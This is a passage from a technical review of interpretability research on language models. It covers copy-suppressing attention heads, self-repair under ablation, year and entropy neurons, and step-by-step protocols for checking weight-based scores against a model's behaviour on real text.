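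L19H13 has a more suppressive score than L31H27 and attends more to the forbidden word, yet it has almost no effect. L39H23 is as important as L34H6 despite a much weaker score and little attention to the forbidden word. It may respond to the instruction in some other way, such as by lowering the answer's logit when it attends to a different token, which the diagonal of M wouldn't show.

### Correlations over all heads

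No study seems to have compared output-value scores with direct effects on ordinary text for all the heads in a model. Elhelo and Geva come closest. They gave five models short prompts such as "This is a document about England" and projected each head's output at the last word onto the vocabulary. From these projections, they calculated the same score they had calculated from M, the share of token pairs in which the second token ranks near the top, or near the bottom for suppression. They correlated the two scores over all the heads in a model.

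For heads in GPT-2 XL that suppress the word they attend to, the correlation was 0.97 when the head could attend only to the last word and 0.71 when it could attend freely. For names, the figures were 0.99 and 0.72. With attention fixed, the main difference from M is the vector at the last word, so the effective embedding seems to be a good substitute for the real one in these prompts. The lower correlations with free attention show how much the result depends on where the head attends. This drop varies by model. For heads that copy names, the correlation was 0.95 in both conditions in Llama 3.1 8B but fell from 0.86 to 0.57 in Pythia 12B.

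These correlations are encouraging, but they don't establish that a weights score predicts suppression in ordinary text. The prompts end with the word being tested, but a copy-suppressing head attends back to an earlier occurrence of a word that the model is about to repeat. The scores use ranks, so they ignore how far a logit falls. Most heads score near zero on both measures, so a few high-scoring heads can produce a strong correlation even if the two measures are barely related among the rest.

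Elhelo and Geva also removed heads to test their effect on the model's answers. Removing the heads that copy names reduced Pythia 12B's accuracy at copying names from 100% to 24%, while removing random heads left it at 100%. This experiment covered heads that promote tokens, so it doesn't validate the suppressive scores.

### How removing a head can mislead

Removing a head to see what it does also changes how other components behave, which researchers call self-repair. If L10H7 is removed, for example, L11H10 receives a stronger prediction of the repeated token and suppresses it more.

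Suppose L10H7 lowers a token's logit by 2, and L11H10 then lowers it by another 0.5. If removing L10H7 makes L11H10 lower the logit by 1.5 instead, the final logit rises by only 1. Someone who saw only this result would underestimate L10H7's direct effect by half.

Removing only a head's indirect effects can cause the opposite error. L10H7 still lowers the token's logit, but L11H10 receives an input without that suppression and suppresses the token again. McDougall and colleagues found that removing all of L10H7's indirect paths raised the loss by 0.0016, but by only 0.0008 when they left the path to L11H10 intact. About half of the apparent indirect effect therefore came from L11H10.

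Suppressing heads also hide the importance of copying heads. When McDougall and colleagues removed the three main heads that copy the correct name in Mary-and-John sentences, later components partly made up for the loss. To divide the credit, they measured each later component's contribution to the correct name's lead before the removal, x_c, and after it, y_c. Component c's share of the self-repair is then

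(y_c − x_c) / Σ_i (y_i − x_i)

When the main copying heads are removed, L10H7 and L11H10 have less to suppress, which accounts for 39% of the recovery in the correct name's lead. Much of the rest comes from backup heads, which then attend more to the name and raise its logit. Because both kinds of head contribute, a recovery alone doesn't identify a suppressing head.

Even a model's final normalisation can compensate for removing a head. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) examined a head in the last attention layer of Pythia-160M, also numbered L11H10 but unrelated to the one in GPT-2. Attention and MLP layers run in parallel in this model, so only the final normalisation could respond to the head's removal. Setting the head's output to zero sometimes increased the correct answer's lead, even though the head's direct effect was positive.

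This can happen because the head's output also affects the scale factor s. Suppose the correct answer leads by 11 before division by s, the head supplies 1 of that 11, and s is 10. The final lead is 1.1. Removing the head reduces the lead before division to 10, but if s falls to 8, the final lead rises to 1.25. The same study found self-repair too noisy to summarise reliably as a fraction of a head's direct effect.

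Replacing a head's output with its output on another prompt can cause errors, because it may insert a different name as well as remove the original one. Dahiya and Blondin avoid this by averaging the head's output over many pairs of names in both orders, using prompts they don't include in the evaluation. An ablation should therefore supplement a measurement of direct effects, which keeps the rest of the run unchanged.

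### A protocol for a whole model

The following procedure would provide the missing comparison between weights and direct effects.

The first step is to score every head from its weights by computing the share of tokens whose diagonal entry is among the 10 lowest in its column, the median diagonal entry and the copying score. This step includes saving the per-token results along with the summaries, and setting the cutoffs before measuring any behaviour.

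**2. Measure direct effects on text.** Run the model on documents from several sources. For each head and each pair of positions, i and an earlier or equal j, calculate the change in the logit of the token t at position j:

d = A_ij ū_t · W_O W_V x_j / s

Here x_j is the normalised input to the head, including the folded weights, and ū_t is the token's row in the folded and centred unembedding. Each record should include the attention weight, the token's rank and whether the model was already predicting that token. Pairs with little attention should be included, since a 10% attention threshold would hide idle heads. The marker that opens the text should be excluded, and attention to it reported separately.

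**3. Separate the effect per unit of attention from the total.** Dividing d by A_ij gives the head's effect per unit of attention, which M should predict. The undivided d also depends on how much the head attends. In the following invented example, each head's effect per unit of attention is constant throughout the text.

| Head | Tokens in the bottom 10, from weights | Logit change per unit of attention | Mean attention | Mean logit change |
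|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 85% | −6 | 0.20 | −1.20 |
| B | 60% | −4 | 0.01 | −0.04 |
| C | 5% | −1 | 0.30 | −0.30 |
| D | 1% | +1 | 0.40 | +0.40 |
| E | 0% | +3 | 0.20 | +0.60 |

**4. Rank correlations and errors.** Ranking the heads by weights gives the same order as ranking them by effect per unit of attention. Ranking them by mean logit change swaps B and C, so its rank correlation with the ranking by weights is 0.9. If we predict suppression for heads that score above 50% and count a mean change below −0.1 as suppression, B is a false positive and C is a false negative. Half of the predicted suppressors are wrong, and the test misses half of the real ones. A study should therefore report these errors as well as the correlation, and recompute the correlation without the many heads that have almost no effect.

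**5. Averages by token type and by occurrence.** The average by type gives equal weight to each distinct token's mean effect, while the average by occurrence gives equal weight to every pair. A head that suppresses thousands of rare names but not "the" could look strong by type and weak by occurrence. Separate results for names, function words, numbers and pieces of words would show where the two averages differ. A sample of text won't contain the whole vocabulary, so the comparison by type should use a weights score calculated only over the tokens in the sample.

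**6. Does the suppression follow a prediction?** This test compares positions where the model was already predicting the attended token with positions where it wasn't, using the same tokens in both groups. A copy-suppressing head should attend more to the token when the model was already predicting it, and so lower the token's logit more. A head that only erases what it reads may show little difference.

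**7. Examining the disagreements.** A false positive may occur because the head never attends or because context reverses its effect. Elhelo and Geva found 25 heads in GPT-2 Small that earlier studies had not recognised, although their weights implement operations like those of known heads, so a head that seems idle may act in text outside the sample. A false negative may occur because the head suppresses related tokens, which the diagonal misses. One can measure how much later components compensate by removing the head twice, once with those components fixed at their original outputs and once with them free to respond. The uncertainty should be calculated by resampling whole documents, since pairs from the same document often repeat the same few words.

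## Checking neuron scores against the running model

Some neurons in GPT-2 Medium lower the logits of year tokens, but Gurnee and colleagues found that they fire far more often when the next token is a year, such as "1970". Someone labelling one of these neurons from the texts that activate it most would probably write "predicts years", while someone using its output weights would write "lowers years". Both labels can be accurate, because the first describes when the neuron fires and the second describes its effect on the logits.

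### Why a neuron fires before the tokens it suppresses

A neuron acts before the next token is known, so it can only respond to evidence in the context that a year may follow. The same evidence leads other components to raise the logits of years. A neuron that suppresses years is only useful where years are plausible, so it should tend to be active before years.

Suppose a year follows 1% of positions in a text, and the neuron fires at half of those positions and at 2% of the others. It then fires 25 times as often before a year as elsewhere, but a year follows only 20% of the positions where it fires. If the other components give years a combined probability of 50% at the positions where it fires, lowering the logits of all year tokens by about 1.39 corrects this overestimate to 20%.

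The correction makes the prediction worse whenever a year follows. The loss on the choice between a year and something else rises from 0.69 to 1.61 in those cases, and falls from 0.69 to 0.22 when something else follows. The average loss still falls from 0.69 to 0.50, so the neuron helps overall.

We can't tell from firing rates whether real year neurons correct an overestimate. To test this, we could take the positions where a neuron fires and measure how often a year follows, then compare that frequency with the model's average probability of a year, both with and without the neuron.

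### The ensemble proposal

Gurnee and colleagues suggest that many noisy year neurons together give a reliable estimate. Their evidence is this firing pattern and the finding that some neurons raise the same tokens that others lower, but they don't test the suggestion directly.

The benefit depends on how independent the errors are. If n estimates have equally large errors, and the errors of any two have correlation ρ, then averaging them multiplies the error variance by

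ρ + (1 − ρ)/n

With ten neurons, the variance falls to 10% of its original value if the errors are uncorrelated, but only to 55% if their correlation is 0.5. The 55% figure assumes that all ten neurons move the logits in the same direction. When one neuron raises the logits and another lowers them, an error that inflates both activations partly cancels, which might be a reason to have both kinds.

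Gurnee and colleagues list several other possible reasons for the near-duplicate neurons they found. Training with weight decay, which penalises large weights, might spread a computation over many neurons. Some neurons might be left over from earlier in training. Others might respond to the same common feature but to different rare features. Few of the neurons had nearly identical weights. Gurnee and colleagues count this as evidence for both the last explanation and ensembling, but it doesn't distinguish between the two.

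One test would be to train a simple classifier to predict whether a year comes next, using the activations of one year neuron, then five, then all of them, and score it on new text. If the neurons carry partly independent information, the score should keep improving as neurons are added, and by more than it does with random neurons from the same layers.

A second test would check whether the model uses this information. It would group positions by the model's total probability for years and compare each group's average with how often a year follows. Removing more of the year neurons should gradually widen the gap between the two. If removing one neuron causes nearly all of the increase, the ensemble explanation is wrong for year tokens.

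### Neurons that flatten the whole prediction

Some neurons make the leading tokens less probable without singling out any tokens in W_U w_out. Gurnee and colleagues call them entropy neurons, because entropy measures how spread out a prediction is. The first they found was neuron 945 in layer 23 of GPT-2 Medium (L23.945). As described in the first section, it acts through the final normalisation and barely changes the ranking of the tokens. It has the 15th largest weights in the model but the lowest variance in logit effects.

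Researchers measured the effect of neuron L23.945 by fixing its activation at a series of values, and did the same for 20 random neurons from the last two layers. Raising L23.945's activation sharply increased the scale factor s. The loss rose when the model had been underconfident and fell when it had been overconfident.

Suppose the final residual stream vector has a component of length 8 that W_U maps to logits and a component of length 6 in a direction that W_U ignores, for a total length of 10. If a neuron adds 4 in the ignored direction, the total length becomes √(8² + 10²), or about 12.8. Because s is proportional to the length, every logit shrinks to 78% of its value. A token that led another by 2 logits now leads by 1.56, so its odds against the other token fall from 7.4:1 to about 4.8:1.

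Neuron L22.2882, in the previous layer, writes in nearly the opposite direction (cosine −0.886) and makes predictions more certain. In the example, a neuron that removed the component of 6 would shorten the vector to a length of 8 and scale every logit up by a quarter.

Gurnee and colleagues also found that raising the entropy neuron's activation sometimes made the prediction more certain, and took this as a sign that the mechanism may be more complicated. One possible reason is that the ignored component sometimes starts with the opposite sign to what the neuron adds. If it is −6, adding 4 brings it to −2 and shortens the vector. Gurnee and colleagues also caution that fixing an activation shows what a neuron can do, but the model may not use it this way on ordinary text.

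Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, studied that ordinary use. They replaced a neuron's activation a with its average ā, which changes the final vector x to

x′ = x + (ā − a) w_out

They measured the average absolute change in loss twice, first letting s change with x′ (the total effect) and then holding s at its original value (the direct effect). The share of the effect that passes through the normalisation is

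1 − direct effect / total effect

One experiment compared six entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small with 100 random neurons on 25,600 tokens of web text. The direct and total effects of the random neurons didn't differ significantly. Those of the entropy neurons differed substantially, and in some cases the direct effect was only a small fraction of the total.

The entropy neurons in GPT-2 Small write almost entirely into about a dozen of the 768 dimensions that W_U reads, and these dozen have almost no effect on its output. One can therefore test a neuron from the weights by computing how much of w_out's length lies along the singular vectors of W_U with the smallest singular values. In the last layer, the neurons with the largest share of w_out along these vectors also had the largest effects through the normalisation. Stolfo and colleagues found the same kind of neuron in Pythia, Phi-2, Gemma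 2B and Llama 2 7B.

Skew and kurtosis can't identify entropy neurons, because neither depends on the overall size of the entries. If the tiny entries in an entropy neuron's list happen to have a heavy lower tail, the neuron will be misclassified as a suppression neuron. Checking that the variance of the cosines isn't unusually low guards against this.

Neuron 2378 in the last layer of GPT-2 Small appears to act as a hedge. Stolfo and colleagues compared the model's loss with and without capping the neuron's activation at its average. The neuron slightly raises the loss when the model is right, but it prevents large losses when the model is confidently wrong. For example, after "Mes" in one text, the model wrongly predicts "otherapy", and the neuron reduces the resulting loss.

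The neuron is also active when text repeats. In sequences of 100 tokens repeated once, the model becomes very confident during the repeat, and capping the neuron's activation there cut the entropy of the prediction by up to 70%. The activation depends on the induction heads that copy the repeated text. Forcing one such head to attend only to the start of the text reduced the activation significantly, and doing this to three heads together brought it close to its level before the repeat. Like a copy-suppressing head, the neuron makes a copied token less probable, but it does so by shrinking all the logits.

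Stolfo and colleagues describe a second kind of neuron that the test for small token sets can miss. Token frequency neurons raise or lower each logit in proportion to the logarithm of the token's frequency. Let v be the list of log frequencies minus their average. If removing a neuron changes the logits from l to l′, the part of its effect that doesn't run along v is the difference between l and

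l′ + ((l · v − l′ · v) / ‖v‖²) v

In Pythia 410M, this correction considerably reduced the measured effect of five selected neurons. One of them, neuron 417 in layer 23, makes common tokens less likely and rare ones more likely, which moves the model's predictions closer to the word frequencies of ordinary text. The researchers infer that without the neuron, the model would predict common tokens more often than they occur. Because the neuron spreads its effect over the whole vocabulary, it can suppress tokens without having high kurtosis.

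### Splitting a neuron into several directions

A neuron can also fail the test because it affects several sets of tokens, none of which stands out in the combined list. ROTATE, the method that Avrahamy and colleagues use to find high-kurtosis directions near a neuron's weights, tries to separate them. For a weight vector w, it works as follows:

1. Reflect w to get a vector v of the same length. The reflection is I − 2hhᵀ/‖h‖², where h starts as a random vector.
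2. Adjust h to minimise −λ log(1 + K) + 1 − cos(v, w), where K is the excess kurtosis of v's token list and λ sets its importance. The first term rewards a heavy tail, and the cosine keeps v close to w.
3. Save v as a "vocabulary channel", hide the tokens in its tails, and start again with a new h. The experiments repeat this 50 times for each weight vector.

Although the method uses no text, Avrahamy and colleagues tested it on generated sentences. They split the gate vectors of 100 random neurons in each of four layers into channels. For each channel, a language model wrote a description, then 40 sentences that fit the description and 40 that didn't. A channel passed if the neuron's peak activation was significantly higher on the sentences that fit, at the 5% level.

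They compared the channels with features from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), networks trained to express residual stream vectors as combinations of a few learned directions. For each neuron, they chose the features most aligned with its gate vector. The table gives the share that passed.

| Source of the descriptions | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 18 | Llama 3.1 8B, layer 22 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 4 | Gemma 2 2B, layer 18 |
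|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROTATE channels | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.46 | 0.47 |
| SAE features, described the same way | 0.49 | 0.46 | 0.34 | 0.37 |
| SAE features, published descriptions | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.33 | 0.35 |
| Random baseline | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.24 |

ROTATE scores highest in every layer, but these scores don't come from weights alone, because the language model that described each channel was given the texts that activated it most as well as its top 50 tokens. The random baseline is also well above the 5% expected for unrelated descriptions at this significance level, which suggests that the two groups of sentences differ in other ways that affect the neurons.

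A further experiment removed one channel from the gate vector. The neuron's activation fell towards zero on texts assigned to that channel and stayed about the same on texts assigned to others. Part of this difference follows from the design. Each text was assigned to the channel that had the largest dot product with the text's residual stream vector, so removing that channel is likely to change the activation most.

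Avrahamy and colleagues also tried a much simpler method. They treated the top 50 tokens in the raw projection of the gate vector as one channel, then hid them and took the next 50 as another. On 20 Gemma neurons, only 10% of these channels passed the sentence test. In a second test, a language model had to choose which of five descriptions matched an activating text. The simple method scored 4%, below the 20% expected from guessing, while ROTATE scored 55% to 60% in the same layers.

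This is a reason not to read meaning into every part of a token list, but it doesn't discredit the output-weight test, which selects neurons with unusually heavy tails and examines the extreme tokens in their output weights. The simple method used input weights and included tokens from far down the lists of randomly chosen neurons, where most tokens are probably noise.

ROTATE's channels also contain tokens that don't stand out in the raw list. In a sample of 20 gate vectors, 97.1% of the channels' top tokens were outside the top 200 of the raw list, and their median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000, close to the middle. All of a neuron's output channels act together whenever it fires, so its direct effect on a token is the token's entry in the combined list. If output vectors behave like gate vectors, one channel could appear to suppress a token while the others cancel the effect.

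### What the output-side ablations tested

For output weights, Avrahamy and colleagues used Patchscopes. They gave the model a prompt with a few words, each followed by a copy of itself, and replaced the vector for the next word with a scaled w_out. They then measured the share of generated tokens that were among the channel's top 50. Removing the channel from w_out cut this share by 87% to 90% on average, while removing a different channel of the same neuron raised it by 14% to 24%.

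These experiments measure which tokens the model produces when given the output vector in place of a word. They are evidence about promotion rather than suppression, because they don't test whether the neuron lowers any logits when it fires on ordinary text.

Neuron 9005 in layer 18 of Gemma 2 shows how a score computed from the weights can differ from a neuron's effect in the running model. One of its output channels has a skew of −4.1, with "wasn't", "weren't" and "didn't" in the lower tail. Removing this channel reduced the share of such tokens in the generated text from about 18% to 2%. Like other gated neurons, this one can have large activations of either sign. Its activation is −4.53 on a sentence containing "it wasn't until 1817", where the channel promotes the contractions. On some computer code its activation is +2.76, and there the channel should suppress them. The ablation doesn't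 test this suppression, which may matter little anyway because "wasn't" is an unlikely continuation of code.

### Neurons that suppress the current token

The clearest link between a neuron's trigger and the tokens it suppresses comes from OPT, a family of open models with up to 66 billion parameters. In *Neurons in Large Language Models*, Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023) searched the lower half of the layers for neurons that detect particular tokens. They counted a neuron if one to five tokens accounted for at least 95% of its activity and it fired at least 95% of the time when one of those tokens was the input. The largest model has 5,351 such neurons. Most detect variants of one word, such as "school", "School" and "schools".

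They then multiplied each neuron's output weights by the unembedding. By this measure, over 80% of the detectors lower the scores of the tokens that trigger them. For example, the "school" neuron in layer 10 raises "girl", "boy" and "district" and lowers forms of "school" the most.

Activations on more than 5 million tokens provide the evidence for when these neurons fire, but the evidence that they suppress comes from weights, without an ablation to confirm it. The sign of their effect is certain because OPT uses ReLU, so activations are never negative. 80% of the detectors point away from their triggers, compared with about half expected by chance, which is a clear tendency but not a rule.

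A year neuron in GPT-2 fires before a token it suppresses, whereas a detector in OPT fires on the token it suppresses. Voita and colleagues suggest that the detectors remove the current token's identity from the residual stream as the model turns it into a prediction of the next token. Some attention heads may clear old information in a similar way. This removal doesn't require an earlier prediction that the token will repeat. The detectors are in early layers, so later layers may change their effect before it reaches the logits. Each detector targets only a few spellings, so the kurtosis test could easily miss it.

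### A procedure for one neuron

The following steps check whether a neuron suppresses the tokens that its output weights suggest.

1. Choose the token set T from the weights before running the model, for example all years in the lower tail. Choose a cutoff for a meaningful logit change as well.
2. Run the model on varied documents and record the neuron's activation with its sign, the scale factor s, the model's logits and the actual next token. The sign is essential for gated neurons.
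3. For each position and each token t, multiply the activation by the output weights:

   d_t = (a − ā) ū_t · w_out / s

Here ū_t is the same unembedding row as in the protocol for heads. This is the neuron's direct effect compared with its average activity. A suppression neuron should have clearly negative values for T when it is most active.
4. Replace the activation with its average and run the rest of the model again, once with s fixed and once with s free. For a neuron in an earlier layer, also do this with later components held at their original outputs, so that self-repair doesn't hide the effect.
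5. Subtract the new logits from the originals and compare the average difference on T with that on other tokens that had similar logits at the same position.

For a neuron in the last layer, ablation with s fixed has to reproduce d_t exactly, so it only checks the arithmetic. Ablation gives new information when s is allowed to change and, for neurons in earlier layers, when later components can respond.

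The choice of comparison tokens in step 5 matters because of entropy neurons. Suppose the years have centred logits of about 8, and a neuron raises s by 5%. Their logits fall by 0.38, while the average logit over the vocabulary stays at zero, so the neuron seems to suppress years specifically if they are compared with the whole vocabulary. But other tokens whose logits were about 8 also fall by 0.38, so comparing the years with those tokens shows no difference. A neuron that specifically suppresses years would lower their logits and leave those of the other tokens almost unchanged.

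An evaluation should report the change in loss separately for positions where the next token is in T and positions where it isn't. If the neuron reduces an overestimate of the probability of tokens in T, removing it should lower the loss in the first group, raise it in the second, and raise the average. If the average doesn't rise, the neuron may still suppress the tokens in T, but the sample gives no evidence that this improves the model's predictions.
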